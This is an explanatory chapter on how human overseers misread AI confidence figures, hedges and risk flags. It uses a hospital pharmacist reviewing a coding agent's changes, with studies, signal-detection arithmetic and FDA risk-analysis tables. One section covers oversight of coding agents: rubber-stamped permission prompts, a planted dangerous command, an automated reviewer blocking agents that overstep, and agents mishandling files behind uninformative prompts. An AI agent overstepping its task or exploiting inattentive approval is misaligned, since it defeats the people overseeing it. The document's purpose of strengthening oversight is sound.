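| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for a consistent bias in a confidence signal about as well as they learned to use an unbiased signal. They found a reversed signal much harder to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in the reversed condition were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each other condition.

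To describe the learning, the researchers fitted a model with two quantities per person. Write c for the displayed confidence, v for the chance of being right that the person believes, and L(x) for the log-odds ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). Then

L(v) = b + w × L(c)

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to the displayed figure. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 reads every figure exactly as displayed. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, but individuals varied widely. With those values, a reader takes a displayed 50% to mean about 65%, 90% to mean about 89%, and 10% to mean about 29%. The average newcomer would therefore read high figures nearly as intended but trust the AI too much when the figure is low.

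After each trial the model compares belief with outcome. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is g − v, and the two quantities change by

- b: learning rate × (g − v)
- w: learning rate × (g − v) × L(c)

If the AI shows 90% and is wrong, a reader who believed 89% has a surprise of −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1 (the fitted rates differed between people and between b and w), b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and the reader takes the next 90% to mean about 83%. An error at 50% would lower b but leave w unchanged, because L(50%) is zero. Confident mistakes therefore most change how much weight people give the figures.

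In the reversed condition, successful learners ended with an average w of −2.15, which means they had learned to reverse the scale. The others ended at 0.01 and had in effect stopped using the figure. An interface can create a similar problem by displaying uncertainty instead of confidence. In an example from *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), a model wrongly predicts lung cancer and shows an uncertainty of 0.916. An overseer who mistook that number for confidence would read the scale backwards. The label would help, and participants in the reversed condition had none, but designers should not rely on experience to correct the mistake.

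The experiment's conditions favoured learning. Participants got immediate, complete feedback and saw about 25 AI errors in 50 trials. The signal was also unusually informative, since an ideal observer who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. If the hospital's agent fails in 57 of 1,000 changes, as in the calibration example with three confidence levels, the pharmacist would have to review about 440 changes to see 25 failures, and might hear of some only weeks later. The pharmacist would also learn little about harm, because a change like the switch to micrograms works as described and would look like a success.

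### When a correct reading leads to a wrong decision

Feedback can teach people that a system is right only 80% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but not which of those answers are wrong. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 online participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Participants did 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones, with feedback after each.

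The AI was wrong in eight of the paid cases, which the researchers had chosen so that its confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. Participants who saw the confidence figure were right 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 79% for those who saw only the AI's prediction and 78% for those who worked alone. Seeing the confidence figure roughly doubled the odds that people followed a correct prediction. It cut the odds that they followed a wrong prediction by about 40% when the AI's confidence was low, but nearly tripled them when its confidence was high.

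The confidence figure had no significant effect on average across all eight wrong predictions. A test that reported only an overall rate of over-reliance would have missed two large effects that cancelled out. Participants who followed the confident mistakes had not misread the figure, because high confidence usually did mean that the AI was right, and nothing in the figure distinguished the exceptions. A fourth group saw the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals", which spells out the reference class. They scored 81.5%, about the same as those who saw the confidence figure.

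The same problem affects a result about medical experts. Wang and colleagues asked five experts to review an AI's classifications of blood cells, each shown with an uncertainty score. Each expert judged nine images, six of which the AI had classified wrongly. The experts agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 judgments of misclassified images. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance.

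Three of those six wrong predictions, however, carried a low uncertainty score, so the score was misleading in 15 of the 30 responses. The overall agreement rate of 40% therefore doesn't show how often the experts ignored a warning. The number could range from none, if all 12 agreements came from those 15 responses, to 12 out of 15, if they all came from the other three images. The study also had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores reduced agreement, increased it or had no effect.

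The experts then saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which showed the parts of the cell that had made the model unsure, and said whether it changed their confidence in the prediction. For wrong predictions with high uncertainty, their confidence tended to fall, as the designers hoped. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, it rose in four responses, and each time the expert said this was because the explanation matched their own sources of doubt. This is a misreading, because a shared doubt shows that the model attends to sensible things but is not new evidence that its answer is right. Five experts are too few to show how common the misreading is, but a test team can easily look for it.

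### Hedges on the right and wrong items

Hedging lowers overseers' confidence, but it helps them only if it lowers their confidence in the outputs that are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues divided 210 participants into five groups of 41 to 43. The first group saw the AI's ordinary message, and the second also saw a description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth saw the message and description with hedges added to some moves. For the third group, the researchers used the answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For the fourth, they hedged wherever the model's own measured uncertainty was high, as a real product would have to. The fifth group saw the ordinary message but could also see the puzzle board.

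The right-hand column below combines the two acceptance rates into the share of decisions that were right, given that 36.4% of the moves were correct. A decision was right if the participant accepted a correct move or did not accept a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 86 | 79% | 78% | 43% |
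| Description added | 86 | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 59 | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges from model's uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Ordinary message, board visible | 83 | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Both kinds of hedging lowered apparent confidence by nearly the same amount, so participants clearly recognised the hedges. Only the hedges placed with knowledge of the answers improved decisions, and participants who received them did about as well as those who could see the board. The statistical evidence that these hedges improved decisions over the description alone is moderate. The fall in accepted wrong moves just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the improvement in telling right moves from wrong ones was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

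Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were barely better than random at identifying wrong moves, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. When the model hedged on correct moves, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Those participants had read the hedge as the designers intended and rejected good moves as a result, so the designers would have to fix the signal.

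The experiment doesn't settle whether people take the absence of a hedge as a sign that a move is correct. When the model failed to hedge a wrong move, people accepted it slightly more often than when they saw the description alone (62% versus 56%). But in the group whose hedges were always accurate, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because the hedges made people more careful in general. Participants were also judging recordings and only saying what they would do, so asking the AI for an explanation had no downside for them. A pharmacist with a long queue may accept a hedged change to save time.

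### Rejecting a confident verdict

In most of these experiments, people followed confident outputs more readily. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, report the opposite. Their 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident and judged whether the writer was lying. A fictitious AI gave its verdict on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same kind of slider. The AI was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other.

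The more confident the AI was, the further participants moved from its position, especially when it classified an account as a lie. On average, they shifted its "lie" verdicts 19 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie".

Part of the effect may come from the slider. A participant who ignores the AI and leaves the slider at the midpoint is 5 points from a verdict of −5 and 45 points from a verdict of −45, so the distance grows with the AI's confidence even though the participant has not reacted to it. But with the 89% model, the absolute size of the deviations did not vary with confidence.

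The evidence that people lost useful information is firmer. It comes from the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5. The accurate model alone reached 0.90, but participants who had its help reached only 0.76, so they would have done better by copying it.

It is unclear whether participants misread the AI's confidence. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one. Participants did worse because they overruled the verdicts, not because they disregarded the confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that they overruled the AI because people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and hesitate to accuse somebody. A person worried about the consequences of a mistaken accusation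 might believe the AI and still refuse to accuse. Participants reported their belief and their verdict with a single slider movement, so the data cannot separate the two.

A pharmacist could face a similar conflict if a change implied that a senior doctor's dosage table was wrong. The moderator should then ask how likely the change is to be correct before asking what the pharmacist would do.

### Why displayed confidence helps in some experiments

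Behzad and colleagues found that people predicted incomes better with an AI's help when they were shown its confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had found no improvement on the same kind of task. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary of the 2020 study, participants relied more on high-confidence predictions than on low-confidence ones, but they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low confidence figure gave them a reason to be careful but no better answer. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the confidence figure did better than either the AI or people alone, so they must have corrected some of the AI's errors.

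The overseer's options thus affect what a display can achieve. The pharmacist knows more than the agent about drugs but less about software. If a low percentage reflects doubt about the code, the pharmacist's judgement will add little, and the display is useful mainly because the pharmacist can escalate the change to an engineer. A test that removed the escalate button to simplify scoring would make the display look less useful than it is.

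Feedback may explain other differences. Poelitz and colleagues also report that Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's stated confidence affects what people believe about it, but that the accuracy they observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept its answers. This agrees with the rapid learning in the dots experiment. Participants in the lie-detection study and those who judged the puzzle recordings got no such feedback, so their results are better evidence about people who are new to a system than about experienced users.

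Rezaeian and colleagues report that high confidence made clinicians less accurate in the ultrasound study, probably through over-reliance, which seems to conflict with the income experiment. But that drop was only 1.5 percentage points and was reported as significant, while an 8.7-point drop under low confidence was not. The difference in the number of images between the two groups doesn't easily explain this, and the table may contain an error. The result is therefore a weak basis for designing a test.

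### Misreadings to provoke in a test

A test will reveal a misreading only if it includes a case where the misreading and the correct reading lead to different answers. The following cases do that for the misreadings above and for two more misreadings from the analysis of what counts as a correct reading.

- **Height taken for uncertainty.** On a chart, make the day with the highest forecast different from the day with the widest band, then ask which forecast is least certain.
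- **A range taken as a hard limit.** Show "3.6 to 4.6" with 90% coverage and ask whether the true value could be 4.8.
- **A list taken as equal odds.** Show two possible diagnoses and ask what the list reveals about which is more likely.
- **Length taken for accuracy.** Give two groups the same change at the same percentage, one with a short description and the other with a long one. Ask how many of 100 such changes would work.
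- **A scale read backwards.** If the interface shows uncertainty scores, put a 0.9 beside a 0.2 and ask which output needs more checking.
- **A missing hedge taken as an all-clear.** Include a harmful change with a confident description, and ask what the absence of a warning means before asking for a decision.
- **Shared doubt taken as support.** Show an explanation of uncertainty that points to the line an expert would worry about anyway. Ask whether it makes the change more likely to be correct, and why.
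- **An old correction applied to a new system.** Tell experienced users that an update has recalibrated the percentages, and see whether they still subtract ten points.

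## How people misread risk flags

To interpret a risk flag, the pharmacist needs to know roughly how common harm is among both flagged and unflagged changes, because some flagged changes are harmless and some unflagged ones are harmful. The pharmacist can miss this because a flag is either on or off, so it looks easier to read than a percentage.

### What a flag and its absence mean

In the change-review example, the flag divides the 1,000 changes as follows.

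| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 | 24.6% |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 | 0.4% |
| All changes | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

About one in four flagged changes is harmful. This share is the flag's positive predictive value. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged changes that are harmless, is 99.6% here.

Developers usually measure something else: how often the system flags harmful cases and how often it flags harmless ones. Here it flags 16 of 20 harmful changes, a hit rate of 80%, and 49 of 980 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Bayes' rule, which *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* applies to medical tests, converts these rates into predictive values. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of all changes that are harmful. Then

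- P(harmful, given a flag) = hp ÷ (hp + f(1 − p)) = 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049) = 24.6%
- P(harmful, given no flag) = (1 − h)p ÷ ((1 − h)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)) = 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.931) = 0.4%

The rule is easier to follow in odds. Before the pharmacist looks for a flag, the odds that a change is harmful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by h ÷ f, or 16, making them 16 to 49. The absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − h) ÷ (1 − f), or about 0.21. These multipliers stay the same when harmful changes become rarer, but the resulting probabilities fall.

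| Harmful changes per 1,000 | Harmful among flagged | Harmful among unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

If the agent improved until only 1 change in 1,000 was harmful, more than 98% of flags would be false alarms, even with the same flagging software. Below about 3 harmful changes in 1,000, a flag alone would no longer raise the probability of harm to the 5% threshold for escalation. An overseer who learned what a flag meant with last year's agent may therefore misread it with this year's. A test that includes too many harmful changes also alters the correct answer, because it makes a flagged change more likely to be harmful.

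Real systems produce similar figures. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in medical imaging, describes FDA-cleared software that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. The software flags 94% of scans that show such a clot and 5% of scans that don't. In a hospital where 3% of scans show one, 63% of the software's flags are false alarms.

### Taking a flag as proof of harm

Many people who see a positive result think the problem is far more likely than it is. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family doctors in Istanbul. In one question, they told the doctors how common a disease was and how accurate its test was, and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to have the disease. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer was 2%. The researchers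 suggest that the question's technical terms may have confused some doctors.

The same doctors' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 10% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The guideline figures were 0.2–0.3% and 2.5–8.7%. In odds, the doctors' estimate rose ninefold, close to the smallest rise the guideline figures allow. They gave the mammogram about the right weight, or slightly too little, and went wrong mainly because their initial estimate was far too high. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a survey of 553 US practitioners, also linked overestimates after a test to overestimates before it.

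A moderator can separate these two mistakes by asking how many of 100 changes are harmful, and then how many of 100 flagged changes are harmful. A pharmacist who answers "30" to the first question doesn't know how rare harm is. One who answers "2" and then "95" is misreading the flag. An answer of "80" to the second question suggests the pharmacist has confused the predictive value with the hit rate. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians often make this mistake, and in earlier research only about 10% calculated the predictive value correctly from rates like these.

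At the hospital's threshold, a flagged change warrants escalation whether the chance of harm is 25% or 95%, so a test that scored only escalation would miss this misreading. The misreading matters when the pharmacist rejects flagged changes outright. Rejecting all 65 would stop 16 harmful changes but also discard 49 harmless ones, some of which may correct real faults.

### Dismissing flags after many false alarms

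With a flag like the hospital's, five flagged changes in a row will all be harmless about a quarter of the time. Such a run is no reason to think the next flag means less, but it may feel like one. Hospital researchers call it alert fatigue when clinicians get so many irrelevant alerts that they begin to ignore alerts in general, including the important ones.

Studies of alert fatigue often report the override rate, the share of alerts after which the clinician goes ahead anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians in two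 Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. The inpatient wards had 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered.

An override is a mistake only if the alert deserved attention. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patient records behind 382 medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judged only 28 of the alerts clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of all the alerts, and the reviewers considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Most of the overrides were therefore justified, but the doctors had also overridden 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, which can't be seen from the overall override rate.

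The 382 alerts were for 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figures do not describe the whole system. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, which also suggests that the overall rate is a poor guide.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. They add that if clinicians wrongly override one type of alert much more often than others, the cause may be that alert's design, because general fatigue should affect all types to a similar degree.

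Radiologists' experience shows how users see false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used FDA-cleared software that flags possible bleeding in the brain. Most head scans show no bleeding, and *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that roughly 40% to 50% of such AI alerts are false in emergency departments that scan a broad mix of patients.

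| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |

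The 3.1% may be less alarming than it looks, even though a flag can catch a missed bleed only when it contradicts the radiologist. A radiologist who doesn't trust a conflicting flag may still look at the scan again, which is the right response to a flag that is often wrong. The 35.4% who thought the software protected them on busy shifts presumably looked again. But this takes time. In one study summarised in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, false flags for bleeding lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds.

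A usability test should therefore hold back some harmful flagged changes until after a long run of false alarms. If the pharmacist escalates harmful changes early on but approves them later, the moderator can ask what the flag means to them now. A pharmacist who still says "about one in four" understands the flag but has stopped acting on it, while one who says "almost nothing" now interprets it differently.

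### Taking no flag as clearance

Labels on some items also affect how people see the rest. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research by Pennycook and colleagues on misinformation warnings. When some posts carried warnings, people trusted the unlabelled posts more because they assumed those had passed a fact check. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool that highlights fallacies in web texts, warns that readers may similarly assume a passage without highlights has no problems.

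Some extra trust in an unflagged change is justified. In the hospital, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of harm from 2% to 0.4%, so the pharmacist should normally accept the change. The pharmacist misreads the missing flag if they think it means the change was checked and found safe. They may then stop reading the altered lines and miss the 4 of 20 harmful changes that have no flag.

The 0.4% is also an average over very different changes. If 40 of the 935 unflagged changes alter a unit, and those 40 include all four harmful ones, then one unflagged unit change in ten is harmful, which is twice the escalation threshold. If the system never flags unit changes, the missing flag on the switch from milligrams to micrograms is no evidence that the switch is safe, and the pharmacist has only their own knowledge of doses to catch an error.

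Asking people whether they check less carefully when there is no flag probably won't show how many do. Only 6.2% of the radiologists agreed that they scrutinised a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result, and Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that people may be reluctant to admit this. Some people make the opposite mistake. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* cites a study in which 56% of participants thought a disease more likely after a negative test than before it. A test should include unflagged harmful changes that a pharmacist could recognise by reading them, and compare how many participants catch them with and without flags elsewhere in the queue.

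### Mistaking a severity colour for a probability

Some interfaces colour their flags by how bad the harm would be. Suppose the hospital uses red for changes that could kill a patient and amber for those that could delay treatment. Of the 65 flagged changes, 15 are red and 50 are amber. One of the red changes (7%) and 15 of the amber ones (30%) are harmful. A pharmacist who reads red as "probably harmful" and amber as "probably fine" is therefore wrong about which changes are more likely to be harmful.

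The colour should instead affect how much risk the pharmacist accepts. If approving a harmful red change is 99 times as bad as escalating needlessly, the threshold for escalating red changes is 1%, and 7% is far above it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the severity of harm separately from its frequency. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. Using sessions that a safety system had already flagged, Anthropic had a model rate the severity of harm from 0, for an easily reversed action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. To test whether participants make this distinction between severity and frequency, a moderator can ask them how many of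 100 red changes and how many of 100 amber ones would turn out to be harmful.

### Poor discrimination or a readiness to approve

A pharmacist who approves a harmful change may be unable to tell it from a harmless one. Or the pharmacist may have suspected it and wanted stronger evidence before escalating. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It treats a reviewer as someone who acts whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

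- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the reviewer's hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of case apart, and a value of zero means not at all. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.) The criterion, c, measures which way the reviewer leans. When a hit means stopping something harmful, a positive c means the reviewer leans towards letting things through.

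Park and colleagues' data supply a real example. The doctors heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, so H is 46.4%. They also heeded 8 of the 348 irrelevant alerts for which the reviewers could judge the response, so F is 2.3%. The corresponding z values are −0.09 and −2.00, which give

- d′ = −0.09 − (−2.00) = 1.9
- c = −½ × (−0.09 − 2.00) = 1.0

The doctors could distinguish relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well, but they leaned strongly towards overriding. Someone who heeded 46.4% of all alerts at random would miss as many relevant ones, but would have a d′ of zero, meaning no ability to tell the two kinds apart. That person would need better information about each case, while the doctors seem to have needed a reason to act on weaker suspicions. These figures are rough because they pool many doctors and because the reviewers agreed only fairly well about which responses were appropriate.

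Whether a reviewer approves too readily depends on the costs and on how common harm is. If the evidence varies equally for harmful and harmless cases, as the formulas assume, the best criterion is

c* = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(harmless ÷ harmful) × (cost of a needless escalation ÷ cost of approving a harmful change)]

For the 65 flagged changes, the bracket is (49 ÷ 16) × (1 ÷ 19) = 0.16. With a d′ of 1.9, c* is about −0.96, so the pharmacist should lean towards escalation. A pharmacist with the doctors' criterion would approve eight or nine of the 16 harmful flagged changes and needlessly escalate one harmless one. At the best criterion, they would approve fewer than one harmful change on average and needlessly escalate about 25 harmless ones. Their combined errors would then be equivalent to 33 needless escalations, down from about 164. Without the flag, the pharmacist would be judging all the changes,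 and harm is so rare among them that c* is about +0.5 and a lean towards approval is correct.

### What approval rates for AI agents show

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or open a file. These prompts work like risk flags, and many of them appear on harmless actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. The company acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, but it takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

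The approval rate alone does not support that conclusion. In the hospital, a perfect pharmacist would approve 980 of the 1,000 changes, or 98%. A pharmacist who rejected 20 changes at random would also approve 98%, but would on average catch fewer than one of the 20 harmful ones. A reviewer can also approve nearly everything and still catch most of what is dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approved 99.1% of real requests from a coding agent to act outside its restricted workspace. In separate tests, it blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped in harmful ways.

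Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the difference in rejection rates may reflect differences between the prompts as much as how attentive people are.

Planting a harmful action is a much more informative way to test whether people read permission prompts carefully. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but many still evidently approved a command that a careful reader should have refused.

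The experiment does not show whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to refuse, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the harmless prompts. d′ would be about 0.8 if testers refused 3% of those prompts, and about 1.7 if they refused 0.3%. The decline over long sessions could likewise have occurred because testers became worse at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones, more ready to approve, or both.

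In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and 5.9% of those that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them probably welcomed the call, even though Yan counted it as overreach. Excluding the call raises the share of overreaching actions blocked to 68% and d′ to about 2.0, so the result depends partly on which actions the researcher counts as overreach.

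Yan's data also cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts will make people more careful. Another group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18. When prompts for overreaching actions appeared, this group approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The rules determined which prompts appeared, so the two groups did not see exactly the same ones.

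A rising approval rate is hard to interpret too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because approvals rose with a reviewer's experience but barely rose with the calendar date. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

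Researchers can ask people directly how they review, but the results depend on honest and accurate answers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software should not treat it as a sign of trust.

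Close attention is not always enough, because some prompts leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. A reviewer who sees only that line cannot tell whether the script is harmless or destructive.

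## Finding the misreadings that could cause harm

Overseers can misread a display in more ways than one test session can cover, so the test team has to choose which misreadings to look for. Device manufacturers make this choice in their use-related risk analysis table.

### The columns of the table

The format the FDA recommends in its May 2026 guidance has nine columns. The first two hold a number and a name for the user task. The next three list a possible use error, the hazardous situation it creates, and the harm that could result. In the next two, the manufacturer rates the severity of that harm, usually on its own scale, and records whether the task is critical. The last two describe what the designers have done about the error, called the risk control measure, and how the manufacturer will check that it works.

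The FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft for drugs and drug-device combinations, uses an injector pen as an example. The user has to press a green button against the skin for ten seconds. Letting go early delivers only part of the dose, and even one such error may leave the symptoms less well controlled, so the task is critical. As a control measure, the instructions tell the user to hold the button until it clicks, and participants in the final test have to perform the injection. Pulling off the cap is not a critical task, because a user who doesn't do it at first only delays a treatment that isn't urgent.

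The manufacturer should update the table as new risks come to light, as FDA staff explained at the July town hall.

### Dividing the review into tasks

To fill in the first columns, the team needs a task analysis, which breaks the use of the product into a sequence of steps. For the pharmacist, it might look like this:

1. Read the agent's description of the change.
2. Look for a risk flag.
3. Read the confidence percentage.
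4. Interpret the percentage.
5. Interpret the flag or its absence.
6. Read the altered lines.
7. Decide whether to accept, reject or escalate the change.
8. Press the corresponding button.

For each task, the analyst asks what the user has to perceive, interpret and physically do. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA describes typical problems at each point. Information may be hard to notice or easy to misinterpret, a step may conflict with the user's past experience, or the user may act at the wrong moment. In task 5, past experience could mislead the pharmacist. If their dispensing software shows a warning until a second person has checked a prescription, they may assume that an unflagged change has also had a second check.

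Tasks 4 and 5 happen entirely in the pharmacist's head. They resemble what the FDA's 2024 draft calls knowledge tasks, which depend on understanding information and are hard to judge by watching someone use the product. The draft recommends listing these alongside the physical tasks. A list of only visible actions would go straight from reading the percentage to pressing the button, with no row for most of the misreadings in the experiments.

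The simplest use error is skipping a task. Task 6 is probably the easiest to skip, because the pharmacist can accept a change without scrolling through the altered lines. It is also the pharmacist's best chance of catching an unflagged harmful change.

### Looking for possible errors

One way to find possible errors is failure mode and effects analysis. A team that includes experienced users, an engineer and a human factors specialist takes each task, suggests ways it could go wrong and works out the consequences. For task 4, somebody might suggest that the pharmacist misreads 96% as the chance that a change is safe, and the team would then ask what that pharmacist might approve.

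Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a bad outcome back to its possible causes. In the hospital, the outcome could be that a harmful change goes live. This happens if the agent proposes such a change and the pharmacist accepts it, which can come about in two ways:

- The change has a flag, like 16 of the 20 harmful changes, and the pharmacist misses the flag, misunderstands it, dismisses it or presses the wrong button.
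- The change has no flag, like the other 4, and the pharmacist skips the altered lines or reads them without recognising the danger.

The tree shows that a larger or better-worded flag can prevent only the first kind of failure. A team that worked forward from the flag might miss this, because each of its ideas would start with a flag on the screen.

Experts can also review the interface before anyone tests it. A human factors specialist can compare it with established design principles, and a senior pharmacist can predict where colleagues will go wrong. The FDA notes that several reviewers are likely to find more problems than a single reviewer. The team can also watch pharmacists review changes in an existing system and ask why they made each decision.

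The FDA's suggested sources for known problems include complaint files, staff who train customers, journal articles and public databases of incidents. The experiments on misread displays are another source. If hospital planners looked for the peak of an uncertainty band when they should have compared its width, a manufacturer that uses such a band can add that misreading to its table.

These methods find only what the team can imagine or has already seen, so formative evaluation still has to follow them.

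### Four rows for the hospital

The first seven columns for four of the pharmacist's possible errors could read as follows.

| No. | User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Severity | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look for a risk flag | Does not notice the flag on a change that raises the overdose threshold | The software no longer warns doctors of some overdoses | A patient receives a toxic dose | Death | Yes |
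| 4 | Interpret the percentage | Takes 96% as the chance that a change is safe, and accepts a new rounding rule | The software rounds children's doses up to whole milligrams | A baby gets 1 mg of morphine when the doctor meant 0.3 mg, and stops breathing | Death | Yes |
| 5 | Interpret the absence of a flag | Thinks somebody has checked the change, and skips the altered lines | A dose field switches from milligrams to micrograms | A patient gets almost none of a blood thinner and has a stroke | Death or permanent injury | Yes |
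| 7 | Decide what to do | Dismisses a correct flag as another false alarm | The software no longer warns of penicillin allergies | A patient has a severe allergic reaction | Death | Yes |

The rounding rule works as described, so the agent's confidence in it may be justified. In the last row, the pharmacist may understand the flag but be tired of false alarms.

The remaining columns hold the control measures and the ways of checking them. These measures are only examples.

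| No. | Risk control measure | How the final test checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The flag sits next to the accept button | Simulated review that includes a flagged harmful change; observers record whether the participant notices the flag |
| 4 | A label says that the percentage does not measure safety | Knowledge task: "This change worked as described and a patient was harmed. Was the 96% wrong?" |
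| 5 | The altered lines appear above the accept button | Simulated review with an unflagged change that a pharmacist could recognise as harmful, then a question about what the missing flag means |
| 7 | The flag gives its reason, such as "removes an allergy warning" | Simulated review with a harmful flagged change after many false alarms, then an interview |

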